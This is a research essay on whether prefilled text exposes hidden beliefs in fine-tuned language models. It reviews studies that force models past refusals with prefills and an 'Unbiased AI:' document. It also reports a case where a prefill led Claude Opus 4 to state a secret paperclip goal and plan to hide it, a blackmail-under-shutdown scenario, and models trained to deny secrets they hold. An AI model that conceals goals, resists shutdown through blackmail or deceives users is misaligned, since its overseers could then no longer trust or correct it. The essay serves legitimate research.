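Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested a formula of this kind in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 chat exchanges in which the assistant answered yes or no as a particular persona would, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question as that persona. The experiment is close to a prefill study because the earlier exchanges are invented.

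In their model, the log-odds of a persona are the sum of two terms:

**log-odds of the persona = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of the context**

Each additional exchange increases the second term. The probability of answering in character should therefore rise slowly, then sharply, then level off, and it did. Steering the model's activations towards a persona shifted the curve as if the persona's prior had changed. On data not used for fitting, the predictions correlated 0.98 with Llama's behaviour, averaged over five personas.

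The log-likelihood ratio grew more slowly than the number of exchanges. Multiplying token probabilities as if each token were independent evidence, as in the 30-token calculation, may therefore exaggerate how quickly a real model switches authors.

The close fit also doesn't show that the model was inferring an author. Bigelow and colleagues state their theory for concepts in general, and they also applied it to a task with swapped sentiment labels, which involves no persona. A model that only kept its answers consistent with earlier ones would produce a similar curve, because each example would make a consistent answer more likely. Their results therefore support the author account's arithmetic better than its claim that the model infers an author.

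### A prefill can change the assistant instead of replacing it

The possible authors include food writers and different versions of the assistant. One version might be honest about oven temperatures, another might be mistaken, and a third might know the right temperature and hide it. A prefill can make one of these versions more likely while the model still writes as an assistant.

An example from Marks and colleagues should worry anyone who uses prefills to uncover secrets. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and started its reasoning with a sentence about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, stopping before they named the goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", planned how to keep this hidden, and gave the user a harmless answer.

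Making paperclips is a stock example of a dangerous goal in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's post-training encouraged this goal. The prefill presupposed a secret, and they think the model completed it with a goal that an AI character with a secret might plausibly have.

The prefill "Honestly, the real temperature is" could have the same effect on the cake model. An assistant that has been hiding something is more likely to write those words than a sincere one, so the prefill makes the model more likely to continue as an assistant with something to hide. That character needs a real answer to confess, and 350°F is the obvious one. The continuation would then express the hidden belief of a character the prefill created, even if the ordinary assistant had no such belief.

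Fine-tuning may also change which version of the assistant is the default. Marks and colleagues suggest that training a model on a particular answer makes it more like a character who would give that answer. For example, training a model to use archaic bird names can also make it state that the United States has 38 states, as though the assistant lived in the 19th century. Someone who says that cakes bake at 450°F might be misinformed, joking or lying. The assistant's belief has changed if training favours the misinformed character, whereas it has a hidden belief if training favours the liar. Both characters would give the same training answers, so those answers alone do not show which one the model has learned.

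The other-author explanation predicts fewer reversions after training on documents than after training on question-and-answer pairs. Question-and-answer pairs are evidence about what the assistant says, so training on them may not change the cake recipes that other authors write. Training on documents that describe 450°F as the standard temperature could change what every author writes, because those documents are evidence about the world.

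### Who answers for a censored model?

Some Chinese models are a natural test case because their usual answers on political topics differ from what they can write elsewhere. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 90 questions about 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. The researchers generated 960 questions, kept those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and set aside ten for choosing their methods. GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, supplied over 1,500 reference facts, which another model checked.

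They compared three ways of making the models continue inserted text.

- **In the assistant's turn**, they turned the question into the beginning of a statement.
- **In the user's turn**, they had the model continue a message from the user. For Qwen3-32B, this message contradicted the assistant's first answer and began with "No,".
- **Without a chat template**, they presented the text as a document about a censored Chinese AI system. The document showed that system evading the question, remarked that a more objective AI would respond differently, and ended with the label "Unbiased AI:".

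Each model answered every question ten times. A judge model scored each answer's honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness, and checked whether the answer contradicted any reference fact.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: answers with a false claim | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
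| Prefill in the assistant's turn | 53.4 | 29.0% | 23.1 | 48.3% |
| Prefill in the user's turn | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
| Document ending in "Unbiased AI:" | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |

The document worked best of the three in both models. It also worked on much larger models, raising the honesty score from 15.3 to 82.6 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and from 27.1 to 75.6 for Qwen3.5-397B.

With the prefill in the assistant's turn, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's responses containing false claims rose slightly, from 45.4% to 48.3%, which is within the reported errors of about 3 points either way. Refusals fell from 17.6% to 9.0%. If refusals count as containing no false claims, about 55% of the model's actual answers contained one without the prefill and 53% with it. The prefill seems to have made the model answer more often without making those answers much more accurate.

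### Which voice gave the true answers?

In the document, a character called "Unbiased AI" gives the true answers, in contrast to the censored assistant. The completions often included falsehoods too, but presented them as what a censored model would say. The larger models sometimes invented further questions that "Chinese AI" would answer falsely and "Unbiased AI" truthfully. They were writing both characters and giving each the answers that fit it, which doesn't require the censored assistant to hold the views of "Unbiased AI".

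It is unclear how much the label itself contributed. The researchers judged it very effective after reading the completions, but the document also removed the chat template, included criticism of the earlier answer and led to longer replies. A fairer test of the label would change only the name before the final answer.

The prefill in the assistant's turn is harder to interpret, because an opening such as "Human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees" could begin an assistant's answer or a reference article. The prefill may have worked because the model began writing as a different author. A simpler explanation is that it took the model past the point where it would normally refuse or deflect.

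The user-turn prefill moves the words to another speaker, but the results don't clearly show what a user character would say if it spoke at length. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then wrote an assistant reply, which was nearly always still censored. Qwen3-VL-8B tended to stop after a few words, which also explains its low rate of false claims.

Another of the study's methods gives the strongest reason to doubt that a different author is necessary. The researchers added to the context 16 earlier exchanges in which the tested model itself had truthfully answered questions unrelated to Chinese politics. This raised Qwen3-32B's honesty score to 66.1, higher than the document did. The exchanges were in the assistant's own voice, so they gave the model little reason to infer another author. They might have suggested an especially truthful assistant, but random chat exchanges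 also produced much of the improvement. That fits better with a gate, where the censorship training applies mainly to isolated questions.

The exchanges scored 25.8 in Qwen3-VL-8B and 50.5 in Qwen3.5-397B, lower than the document in both models. A change of author may therefore contribute to the score in some models. But naming a new role is not always enough. A system prompt telling Qwen3-VL-8B to act as a neutral encyclopedia raised its score only from 17.2 to 19.8.

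### The information is in the model, whoever speaks

Even if the model is writing as some other author, that author can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. The methods in the censorship study taught the models nothing about the banned topics, so the correct details must have come from the models' weights. If the cake model reliably produces exactly 350°F, it too has retained the information, whether it is writing as the assistant or as a food writer.

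This reply is right about the weights, but the claim of hidden belief is about the assistant. The weights also contain what flat-earthers say about the horizon, and the right prefill would make the model produce it in convincing detail. Nobody would conclude from this that the assistant secretly thinks the Earth is flat. The cake case is no different just because 350°F is correct, since a statement's truth doesn't show which character believes it.

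Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who pretends not to know, or to write as Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The weights contain the results in both cases, but the character is lying only in the first, since Bob's denial is sincere.

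The cake model could be similar, with an assistant that sincerely says 450°F and other authors that still say 350°F. Someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model needs it gone from the weights whichever description is correct, because an attacker can use any character that gives the information. The distinction does matter to someone who wants to know whether the assistant is deceiving its users, since that depends on what the assistant takes to be true.

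For that second purpose, an ordinary question can be more informative than a forced continuation. The researchers in the censorship study showed Qwen3-32B its own earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked it to assess their accuracy. It flagged 80.9% of the untruthful answers and only 8.3% of the truthful ones. The researchers did not write the start of its verdict, so the assistant persona is the natural author. This suggests that the assistant can use information that it omits or contradicts in other answers.

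Even so, the result depended on whether the answer was presented as the model's own. When the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, it answered yes for 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones. When the same kinds of answers were presented as another model's, it flagged 95.5% of the untruthful ones and 29.0% of the truthful ones. The model could recognise many of its falsehoods, but it usually didn't flag them when they were presented as its own. That might be concealment, or a further case of in-between believing.

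### Can we measure departure from the assistant persona?

The surest test of the other-author explanation would be to look inside the model and see which persona is active. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) introduces a partial measure of this for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role. They also collected answers from the model as its normal assistant self. For each set of answers, they averaged the activations over all the tokens the model wrote. The Assistant Axis is the average for the normal assistant minus the average for the roles that the model played fully. Projecting the activations for a new answer onto this axis gives a number that is higher when the model is more like its normal assistant self.

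Moving the activations along the axis changed how the models described themselves. When a prompt cast Qwen as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers moved its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. So the axis affects who the model writes as, and doesn't merely correlate with a difference in style.

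Models also moved along the axis during ordinary conversations. Coding and practical how-to questions kept them near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and demands to reflect on their own nature moved them away. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A plain question about oven temperatures might therefore bring the cake model back towards the assistant after an invented earlier turn in a strange voice. The question would help less against a prefill at the start of the answer, because the strange text then comes after it.

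Lu and colleagues used prefills to find out what the axis means in base models, which have no assistant persona to depart from. They gave these models openings such as "My job is to" and pushed their activations towards the assistant end of the axis. The completions described more supportive and professional roles, including therapists and consultants. This shows that the axis draws on characters from pretraining, but not where a chat model sits on it after an experimenter has written part of the model's answer.

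An experimenter could easily measure this by projecting the cake model's forced continuations onto the axis and checking whether the reversions lie further from the assistant end than the continuations that give 450°F. The projection should be averaged over only the tokens the model generated, since the inserted words would affect the average directly. Output entropy is a poorer substitute because, although it is lowest under the default persona, it also rises for reasons other than a change of persona.

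A shift away from the assistant would be evidence that the author had changed, but the lack of a shift would be harder to interpret. The axis mainly separates the assistant from theatrical or fantastical characters. Reviewers, analysts and consultants lie close to the assistant, and a sensible food writer probably would too, so the measure is least sensitive to the kind of author that the cake example needs. It also measures only distance from the assistant, which doesn't identify the character. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gave harmful answers more often.

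Their method for keeping a model near its usual persona could provide a more direct test. Activation capping sets a minimum τ for the projection and corrects the activations h whenever they fall below it:

**new h = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)**

The vector v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto it. If τ is 5, the formula raises a projection of 3 to 5 by adding 2 units of v, and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. With the best settings, capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

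In the cake model, capping should reduce reversions if they come from an author far from the assistant. It should have less effect if the assistant itself holds a hidden belief, although pushing the model towards its usual persona might also strengthen its usual answer of 450°F. Researchers would therefore need to check that capping preserves the model's knowledge of other baking temperatures, and that pushing the activations equally far in a random direction reduces reversions less.

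## Which controls separate the explanations?

An experimenter can change a prefill's direction, position or style and see whether the reversions change with it. The table shows what each explanation alone predicts for the cake model. The "ordinary rate" is how often the model gives 350°F without a prefill. In every row except the first, training really changed the assistant's answer.

| Explanation | Prefill supports 350°F | Neutral prefill | Prefill supports 450°F | Same text in the user's turn | Text restyled to match the model | Changed voice |
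|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden belief | Far above the ordinary rate | Far above | Somewhat above | Falls to the ordinary rate | No change | No change |
| Consistency with inserted text | Far above | Ordinary rate | Below | Direction matters less | No change | No change |
| Reaction to off-policy text | Above | Above | Slightly above | Falls, unless any unfamiliar context has the same effect | Falls | Rises with strangeness |
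| Another author | Above, if the text sounds unlike the assistant | Above, if the text sounds unlike the assistant | Low | Falls | Falls | Depends on what that author would say |

All four explanations can produce reversions after a prefill that supports 350°F, so a study that uses only such prefills can't distinguish between them. The only difference in that column is that the change-of-author explanation requires a prefill that sounds unlike the assistant.

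A neutral prefill contains no claim for the model to agree with, so if reversions come from consistency with the prefill, they should occur at the ordinary rate. If they come from a hidden belief, they should be common, because any text that replaces the trained opening should bring back the old answer. If they come from off-policy text, the prefill should have some effect when it is strange enough, and if they come from a change of author, the effect again depends on how the text sounds.

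If the model is only being consistent, a prefill that supports 450°F should push the reversion rate below the ordinary one. A hidden belief would still produce some reversions, though the prefill's wording makes them less likely. Off-policy text should have a smaller effect here than elsewhere, because the fine-tuning examples also supported 450°F, so the passage is closer to what the model would write itself. An author who has just argued for a very hot oven will probably set it to 450°F.

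Moving the text to the user's message lets the model write its own opening again. If training suppressed the old answer at the opening, that suppression returns and reversions fall. Reversions also fall if a change of author caused them, because the template now assigns the reply to the assistant. If the model was staying consistent with text that supports 450°F, reversions instead rise towards the ordinary rate, because the text has less influence in the user's message. The off-policy prediction is uncertain, because Park and colleagues found that a distracting sentence disrupted edited facts even more in the user's message than in the model's own turn.

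Restyling the prefill leaves its argument unchanged, so it should not affect a hidden belief or the pull towards consistency. It should reduce reversions caused by strangeness or a change of author. Prefills in different voices can separate these last two explanations. For example, one prefill could sound like a food writer and another like a small child dictating a recipe. Both are strange openings for the assistant, so both could bring back its old answer of 350°F. If the model is writing as somebody else, the food writer should say 350°F, but the child could give any answer.

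In principle, these comparisons are enough to tell the four explanations apart, but most change more than one thing at a time.

### Direction, unrelated text and length

Using all three directions mainly tests consistency. The advice experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is a good template. They tested every question under all 36 combinations of advice, visibility of the first answer and stated accuracy of the adviser. Their baseline was blank advice with the first answer hidden, where any change came from random sampling or small differences in the prompt. The cake experiment needs a similar baseline, in which the experimenter asks the question in slightly different formats without a prefill and counts how often 350°F appears.

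Experimenters also need to check that each prefill favours the option they intended. Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 predict the favoured option from each prefill, and dropped the prefills it got wrong. This works for tastes, but a judge that has learned cake recipes in training might pick 350°F even after a neutral passage. One solution is to change the dish in the passage to an invented one, for which no model has learned a temperature, and see whether the passage shifts the judge's answer.

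If the model reverts after neutral and opposing prefills, consistency cannot be the only cause, but a gate, a change of author and a hidden belief all remain possible causes.

An unrelated prefill of equal length shows how much any interruption matters. The experimenter could insert 25 words about a railway timetable, followed by "The temperature for baking a cake is". If this produces as many reversions as the passage about gentle ovens, the argument in that passage contributed little. But hidden belief can also explain this result, because the timetable also replaces the trained opening. A timetable that has no effect does not rule out a reaction to off-policy text, since other kinds of off-policy text might still cause reversions.

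Varying the length of the prefill gives more distinctive predictions. If the model has a hidden belief, reversions should jump once the prefill has replaced the opening, then stay level. If the model is keeping its answer consistent with the prefill, each extra sentence in favour of 350°F should increase reversions, but extra neutral sentences should not. If the model infers an author from the text, the effect should grow with length and then level off, as in Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiment.

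Surprise should have its largest effect early. Asvin G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B write as various characters and then measured each token's surprisal under the default assistant. Surprisal started well above normal and declined as the model adapted to the voice. Reversions caused by surprise should therefore become less common as a prefill in a steady voice gets longer. A gate is harder to identify this way because it could open at the first unfamiliar words and stay open. Reversions would then continue at longer prefill lengths, as hidden belief also predicts.

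Results can also depend on the exact wording of the prefill. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* compared ten prefills for each model on a validation set. Choosing the most successful one makes sense when the aim is to extract a secret, but researchers testing for belief should report the results for every prefill they tried. Someone who tries enough prefills will probably find one that produces 350°F.

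### Changing who appears to have written the text

Tsui moved text from the assistant's turn to a user's message, which changes both the apparent author and whether the model has to start a new turn. Two further conditions can separate these changes.

| | Model finishes the message | Model replies in a new turn |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the assistant's message | Ordinary prefill | Invented earlier turn |
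| Text in the user's message | Continued user message | Role swap |

Conditions in the same row differ only in whether the model starts a new turn, apart from the extra user message that an invented earlier turn requires. Conditions in the same column differ in whose message contains the text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* showed that experimenters can make models continue a user's message. Running all four conditions could show that a reversion depends on the text being in the assistant's turn, but not that the assistant believes the answer, because that dependence is consistent with all four explanations.

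Experimenters can also leave the text in place and tell the model that another model wrote it. This removed the bias toward a visible answer in Kumaran and colleagues' latitude task, but stated authorship does not always matter. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the harmfulness of insecure code. They told each model that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about the author. A model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across the three conditions.

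When a model rated code that it had itself written in an earlier turn, it judged the code considerably less harmful than when the same code appeared in a user's message. The effect was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written the code. Text that an experimenter puts in the assistant's turn may therefore influence a model less than the model's own words in the same place.

The two studies may disagree because they used the label differently. Khullar and colleagues added it to code in the user's message, where the model had little reason to treat the code as its own. In the latitude task, the label may have cancelled an assumption about authorship that the conversation had already created. If the label reduces reversions in the cake model, that would suggest that apparent authorship matters. If it has no effect, the result would mean little unless the experimenter could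 show that the label had changed whether the model treated the text as its own.

Asking the follow-up question in a fresh conversation removes the inserted text. Khullar and colleagues' results on code correctness show why the conversation should be new. In a fresh conversation, the model rated a randomly chosen patch that passed the software's tests higher than a randomly chosen patch that failed them 99% of the time. When the model rated its own patch in the next turn of the same conversation, the figure fell to 92%.

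If the experimenter asks the cake model "Are you sure?" right after a reversion, the model may just agree with what it wrote. The experimenter can instead start a fresh conversation, show the model a recipe that lists 350°F, and ask whether the temperature is right. If the model says yes, something outside the prefilled context supports 350°F. If it says no, the reversion may have depended on that context, or the ordinary question may have brought back the suppression. Only a yes is strong evidence, and the experimenter could have obtained it without a prefill.

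### Restyling may also change the author

Restyling a prefill to resemble the model's own writing should reduce a reaction to off-policy text. But style is also a clue to authorship, so if the model reverts less often after restyling, it could be because the text is less surprising or because the model has gone back to writing as the assistant.

In an experiment by Asvin G., Llama wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 characters. As the default assistant, it then judged whether it had written each summary. It gave the answer "Me" an average probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's.

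For each character, Asvin G. also measured how much higher the model's output entropy was when the assistant read the text than when the character who wrote it did. The larger this gap was, the less the assistant claimed the text (correlation −0.81). Changing the voice therefore tends to change both the model's certainty and which author it attributes the text to, so restyling can test the two explanations together but can't easily separate them.

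The assistant rated the librarian's text at least as likely to be its own as the summaries it had written, which it gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88. A sensible food writer might be just as hard to distinguish from the assistant, so if reversions continue after an experimenter removes an obviously foreign voice, another plain-spoken author could still be responsible.

Famous passages might help separate surprise from authorship, because they are familiar to the model but clearly written by someone else. Llama had very low entropy on memorised text, such as Shakespeare or the Declaration of Independence, but almost never claimed to have written it. An experimenter could begin the cake model's answer with a well-known line from a cookbook, followed by the neutral opening. If the model reverted more often than after an equally predictable passage in the assistant's style, that would point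 to authorship rather than surprise.

### Text that the model wrote itself

The most direct way to avoid foreign text is to have the model write the prefix. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with hand-written insertions. In one scenario, a reasoning model working as a company's email agent learns that it is about to be shut down and can blackmail the executive responsible. The researchers inserted sentences into its reasoning that might deter it from blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern.

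Some of the sentences were hand-written, and others came from different models or from the same model's reasoning on another run. For the on-policy condition, the researchers resampled the next sentence many times from the model's reasoning so far and kept the versions with the intended meaning.

Resampled sentences reduced blackmail much more than the other insertions did, and for some meanings they eliminated it. They were also less likely to leave the nearby reasoning unchanged, which in the blackmail scenario happened after 11.4% of resampled sentences, 24.5% of hand-written ones and 27.6% of those from the same model's other runs. The words had to be ones the model might produce at that point. As the haggis experiment also suggested, coming from the same model was not enough.

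Some of the difference may come from content. Macar and colleagues matched sentences by comparing numerical representations of their meaning, so a resampled sentence could still be more specific to the scenario than a hand-written one. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about tests that use a hand-written passage about fierce ovens. The cake model may write 350°F afterwards because the passage was easy to ignore, in which case the reversion is less impressive than it looks. Prefixes in favour of 450°F are easy to obtain on-policy, because the fine-tuned model writes them all the time.

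On-policy prefixes have a basic limit, which follows from how the model generates text:

**P(350°F) = Σ P(prefix) × P(350°F | prefix)**

If an experimenter samples prefixes of a given length from the model and uses all of them, the average reversion rate is the ordinary rate, because the average covers all the prefixes the model might write. A higher rate can only come from choosing some prefixes over others.

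On-policy text can still mislead if the experimenter selects which samples to keep. In the earlier example, an experimenter who keeps only the cake model's remarks about burnt crusts will see a reversion rate of 50%, although the ordinary rate is 1%. The experimenter has chosen cases where a reversion was already likely, and the prefixes support 350°F just as a hand-written passage might.

Choosing prefixes by how the reply ended makes this worse by inflating the reversion rate. Suppose half of the burnt-crust remarks lead to 350°F 10% of the time, and the other half 90% of the time, for an average of 50%. Among replies that ended on 350°F, 90% began with a remark from the second group. If the experimenter keeps those remarks as prefixes and generates new continuations, the reversion rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%. To avoid this, experimenters should fix the rule for choosing prefixes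 before they see any endings, report how often the model writes such prefixes by itself, and apply the same rule to prefixes that favour 450°F.

A prefix can also carry the influence of the prompt that produced it. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, then moved the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. If an experimenter has the original cake model write "neutral" prefixes for the fine-tuned one, those prefixes could favour 350°F in ways that a human reader would miss.

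### Comparison with the model before training

Experimenters should also try the same prefills on the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the original model writes 450°F after the passage about fierce ovens, the passage can override the 350°F answer even when no training has suppressed it. The fine-tuned model's failure to revert to 350°F after the same passage would then be weak evidence about what fine-tuning did. If the original model keeps answering 350°F, the rate at which it does so is a baseline for measuring how far each prefill returns the fine-tuned model to its earlier behaviour. The comparison can't show whether that return is due to a belief, a gate or a different author.

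Fine-tuning can also change a model's general habits, such as how readily it corrects text in its own turn. A sibling model can control for this. For each false fact they taught, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained another model on the true version, using the same questions and answer-writing procedure. The cake model learned to say 450°F, so its sibling would learn to say 350°F in the same style. If the fierce-oven passage moved the sibling to 450°F more often than it moved the original model, the training format would have made the sibling easier to steer.

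To test whether a prefill brings out behaviour planted by training, the control should be a model without the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tried ten attacks, five of which used prefills or similar openings, and the hidden behaviour appeared about as often in the control models as in the models that had it planted. Without those controls, the experimenters could have mistaken behaviour suggested by the prefills for behaviour hidden by the training.

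### Is the effect larger for facts the model already knew?

A prefill might suppress anything a model learned in fine-tuning, whether or not it conflicts with what the model learned earlier. To control for this, experimenters can fine-tune the model on some claims that contradict its earlier knowledge and others about which it had learned nothing. They then compare how much the prefill changes the model's answers about each group, a method called difference-in-differences.

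Slocum and colleagues implanted some facts that contradicted the model's training data, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. They also implanted facts about events after that data ended, such as Indonesia's January 2025 withdrawal of its application to join the BRICS group of countries. For the second kind, the model has no earlier answer to revert to, so the outcome has to be any departure from the trained assertion. The rates below are invented.

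| Trained facts | Departures without a prefill | Departures with a prefill | Change | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradict earlier knowledge | 10% | 60% | 50 points | 13.5 |
| No earlier view | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 6.3 |

The excess is 50 − 20 = 30 percentage points. The odds of a departure rise from 0.11 to 1.5 in the first group, a factor of 13.5, and from 0.053 to 0.33 in the second, a factor of 6.3. Dividing 13.5 by 6.3 gives an excess odds ratio of about 2.1, or a difference of 0.76 in log-odds.

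The scale matters because the groups start from different rates. Even if the prefill had multiplied the odds by 6.3 in both groups, departures in the first group would have risen from 10% to 41%, an increase 11 points larger than the second group's. The scale can even determine which group has the larger increase. If departures rose from 20% to 50% in the first group and from 2% to 15% in the second, the first group would have the larger increase in points, but its odds would rise fourfold while the second group's would rise more than eightfold.

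Log-odds are the right scale for testing consistency because the formula for a prefill's pull adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. If that amount is the same for both groups, it cancels out in the difference between them. The excess of 2.1 is therefore evidence against an equal pull on all trained facts, but it doesn't rule out a stronger pull on facts for which the model has a ready alternative.

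A gate works differently, because it mixes two sets of probabilities. Suppose that, before training, the model departed from 98% of the assertions in the first group but only 40% of those in the second, because it already treated many of the second group as plausible. This is realistic, because Slocum and colleagues' model, before they trained it, often agreed with the false claims about events after its original training data ended. Suppose also that the newly trained part departs from 2% of the assertions in each group.

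If the gate gives the old part a weight of 0.08 without a prefill and 0.6 with one, the departure rates with the prefill are:

- **Contradict earlier knowledge:** 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 2% = 60%
- **No earlier view:** 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 2% = 25%

The same calculation with a weight of 0.08 gives 10% and 5%, so a gate that opens equally for both groups reproduces all four rates in the table without any hidden belief. A change of author could also reproduce them, with the weight being the probability that the text has another author.

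Experimenters can check for this by measuring how far the prefill moves each group towards the original model's departure rate. The first group moves 50 of a possible 88 points and the second moves 20 of a possible 35. Both are 57%, so the excess disappears on this scale. An excess that remained would be harder to attribute to a single gate or a single change of author, but it could still arise if training had less firmly established the facts that contradicted earlier knowledge.

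The log-odds estimate also needs a lot of data. With 100 independent continuations for each of the four rates, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 2.1 runs from about 0.6 to 7.6, which includes 1, or no excess. With 1,000, it narrows to between 1.4 and 3.2. Repeated continuations about the same fact are not independent, so adding facts is usually more useful than adding continuations per fact.

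In one of Wang and colleagues' regressions on Claude Opus 4.5, rewriting a prefill in another model's style appeared to make Claude resist it more often. The effect almost vanished when the researchers gave each question its own baseline.

The test also needs a rule for scoring refusals. When Slocum and colleagues asked about events after the training data ended, the untrained model declined about half the time and the fine-tuned model about 20% of the time. They scored only the answers the models gave. In a difference-in-differences test, counting "I don't know" as a departure could considerably change the size of the excess.

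### Has any study combined these controls?

No study appears to have run most of these controls together on a model trained to assert something new. Wang and colleagues come closest. They crossed two directions with three placements and two kinds of authorship, and their regression included an interaction between direction and style, which is a difference-in-differences on the log-odds scale. In separate tests, they disguised the prefills and warned the model about them. But they studied preferences the models already had, so the models had no trained assertion to abandon and no earlier version to be compared with.

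Other studies have tested the role swap, stated authorship, resampled text and matched training on true facts, but only separately.

### A minimal design for the cake model

The cake temperature alone can't support a difference-in-differences test, so the test needs a larger set of facts that includes it. A reasonable minimum, using a large open-weight model, would be as follows.

1. **Choose 80 facts.** Half contradict what the model knew, including the cake temperature, and half concern matters on which it had no view. Keep only facts that the fine-tuned model asserts in all seven phrasings of the question, so that weak training does not pass for hidden belief.
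2. **Compare three models.** These are the original, the fine-tuned model and a sibling trained on the true version of each fact.
3. **Write 12 versions of each prefill.** Combine the three directions with two styles, the model's own and that of a plain reference work, and two positions, the assistant's turn and the user's message. Where there is no earlier answer, choose a fixed alternative for the opposing text to support. Add an unrelated prefill and a condition with no prefill, which makes 14 conditions.
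4. **Generate 20 continuations in each condition.** This comes to 67,200 short texts. Also record the probabilities of the two competing answers at the point where the model has to give one.

If the fine-tuned model has a hidden belief in 350°F, it should give exactly that temperature after neutral text in its own style, and should give it more often than usual even after text that supports 450°F. Restyling the text should make little difference, but moving it to the user's message should make the model answer 450°F again. The effect should also be larger for facts that contradict the model's earlier knowledge, after correcting for the original model's answers. If the model reverts to 350°F only after text that supports 350°F, consistency with that text is enough to explain the result. If it stops reverting when the text matches its own style, the cause is more likely to be the text's strangeness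 or a change of author.

A gate that opened whenever a reply began differently from the training examples could still produce the pattern that hidden belief predicts. An experimenter can test for this by training two versions of the cake model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught models the same false facts using two sets of training answers. One set came from a model instructed to assert the false facts and never admit that they were false. The other came from a model given a coherent world in which the facts were true. Both sets made models state the falsehoods, but the second left less of the original belief in place, according to a truth probe.

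Two cake models trained in these ways could give 450°F equally often, while a measure that uses no prefills shows that the first kept more of the old belief. If forced continuations reveal that belief, that model should revert to it more often after the same neutral text. If both revert equally often, the prefill is probably measuring something else.

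## How well does the method do on models whose secrets are known?

Nobody could check a forced continuation from a real cake model against what the model truly believed. Researchers get around this by choosing a secret and training models to keep it. They can then measure the method's sensitivity, which is how often a prefill brings the secret out. They also need its false-positive rate, which is how often the same prefill produces the "secret" in models that don't have it. Measuring both is called calibration, and sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate is the likelihood ratio of a positive result. Studies of prefills have measured sensitivity much more often than false positives.

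### Three kinds of secret

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it.

- **A taboo word.** A Gemma 2 9B model gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model had to infer it from 300 conversations full of hints.
- **The user's gender.** Another Gemma model answers personal questions as if the user were a woman, or in a second version a man. It recommends the iron intake for that gender but declines to say which gender it has assumed.
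- **A hidden side constraint.** A Llama 3.3 70B model receives an extra instruction in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal it.

The researchers first checked that the models had learned their secrets, using tasks that required the knowledge. One was a set of 400 two-option questions whose answers depended on the user's gender. The trained models did about as well as untrained models that had been told the secret. This check involved no prefills, so it is independent evidence that the models had learned their secrets.

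A smaller model then read the replies and guessed each secret. The figures for the side constraint measure how closely the best of five guesses matched the instruction. The other figures measure how often the guess was right.

| Secret | Direct question | Prefill in the assistant's turn | Prefill in the user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | 1.1% | 4.3% | 7.2% |
| User's gender (guessing gives 50%) | 50.5% | 95.5% | 97.7% |
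| Side constraint | 13.4% | 95.9% | 96.8% |

Prefills revealed two of the three secrets nearly every time. They worked slightly better in the user's turn, where the model was writing as someone other than the assistant, so these successes aren't necessarily confessions by the assistant.

The researchers also ran their tools for reading activations on the untrained models, but they didn't run the prefills on them. This matters most for the side constraint, because untrained Llama can already decode some Base64, so part of the 95.9% may come from an ability that the model never learned to hide.

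### The same secret with ten different openings

The figures for the assistant's turn come from the best of the ten prefills the researchers compared for each model. Every prefill for the side constraint scored between 98% and 100%. Those for the user's gender scored between 44.6% and 88.0%, and half were within six points of guessing. The best gender prefill ended "The gender I've concluded for you is:", and the worst ended "My analysis shows your gender is:". There is no obvious reason why the first should work so much better.

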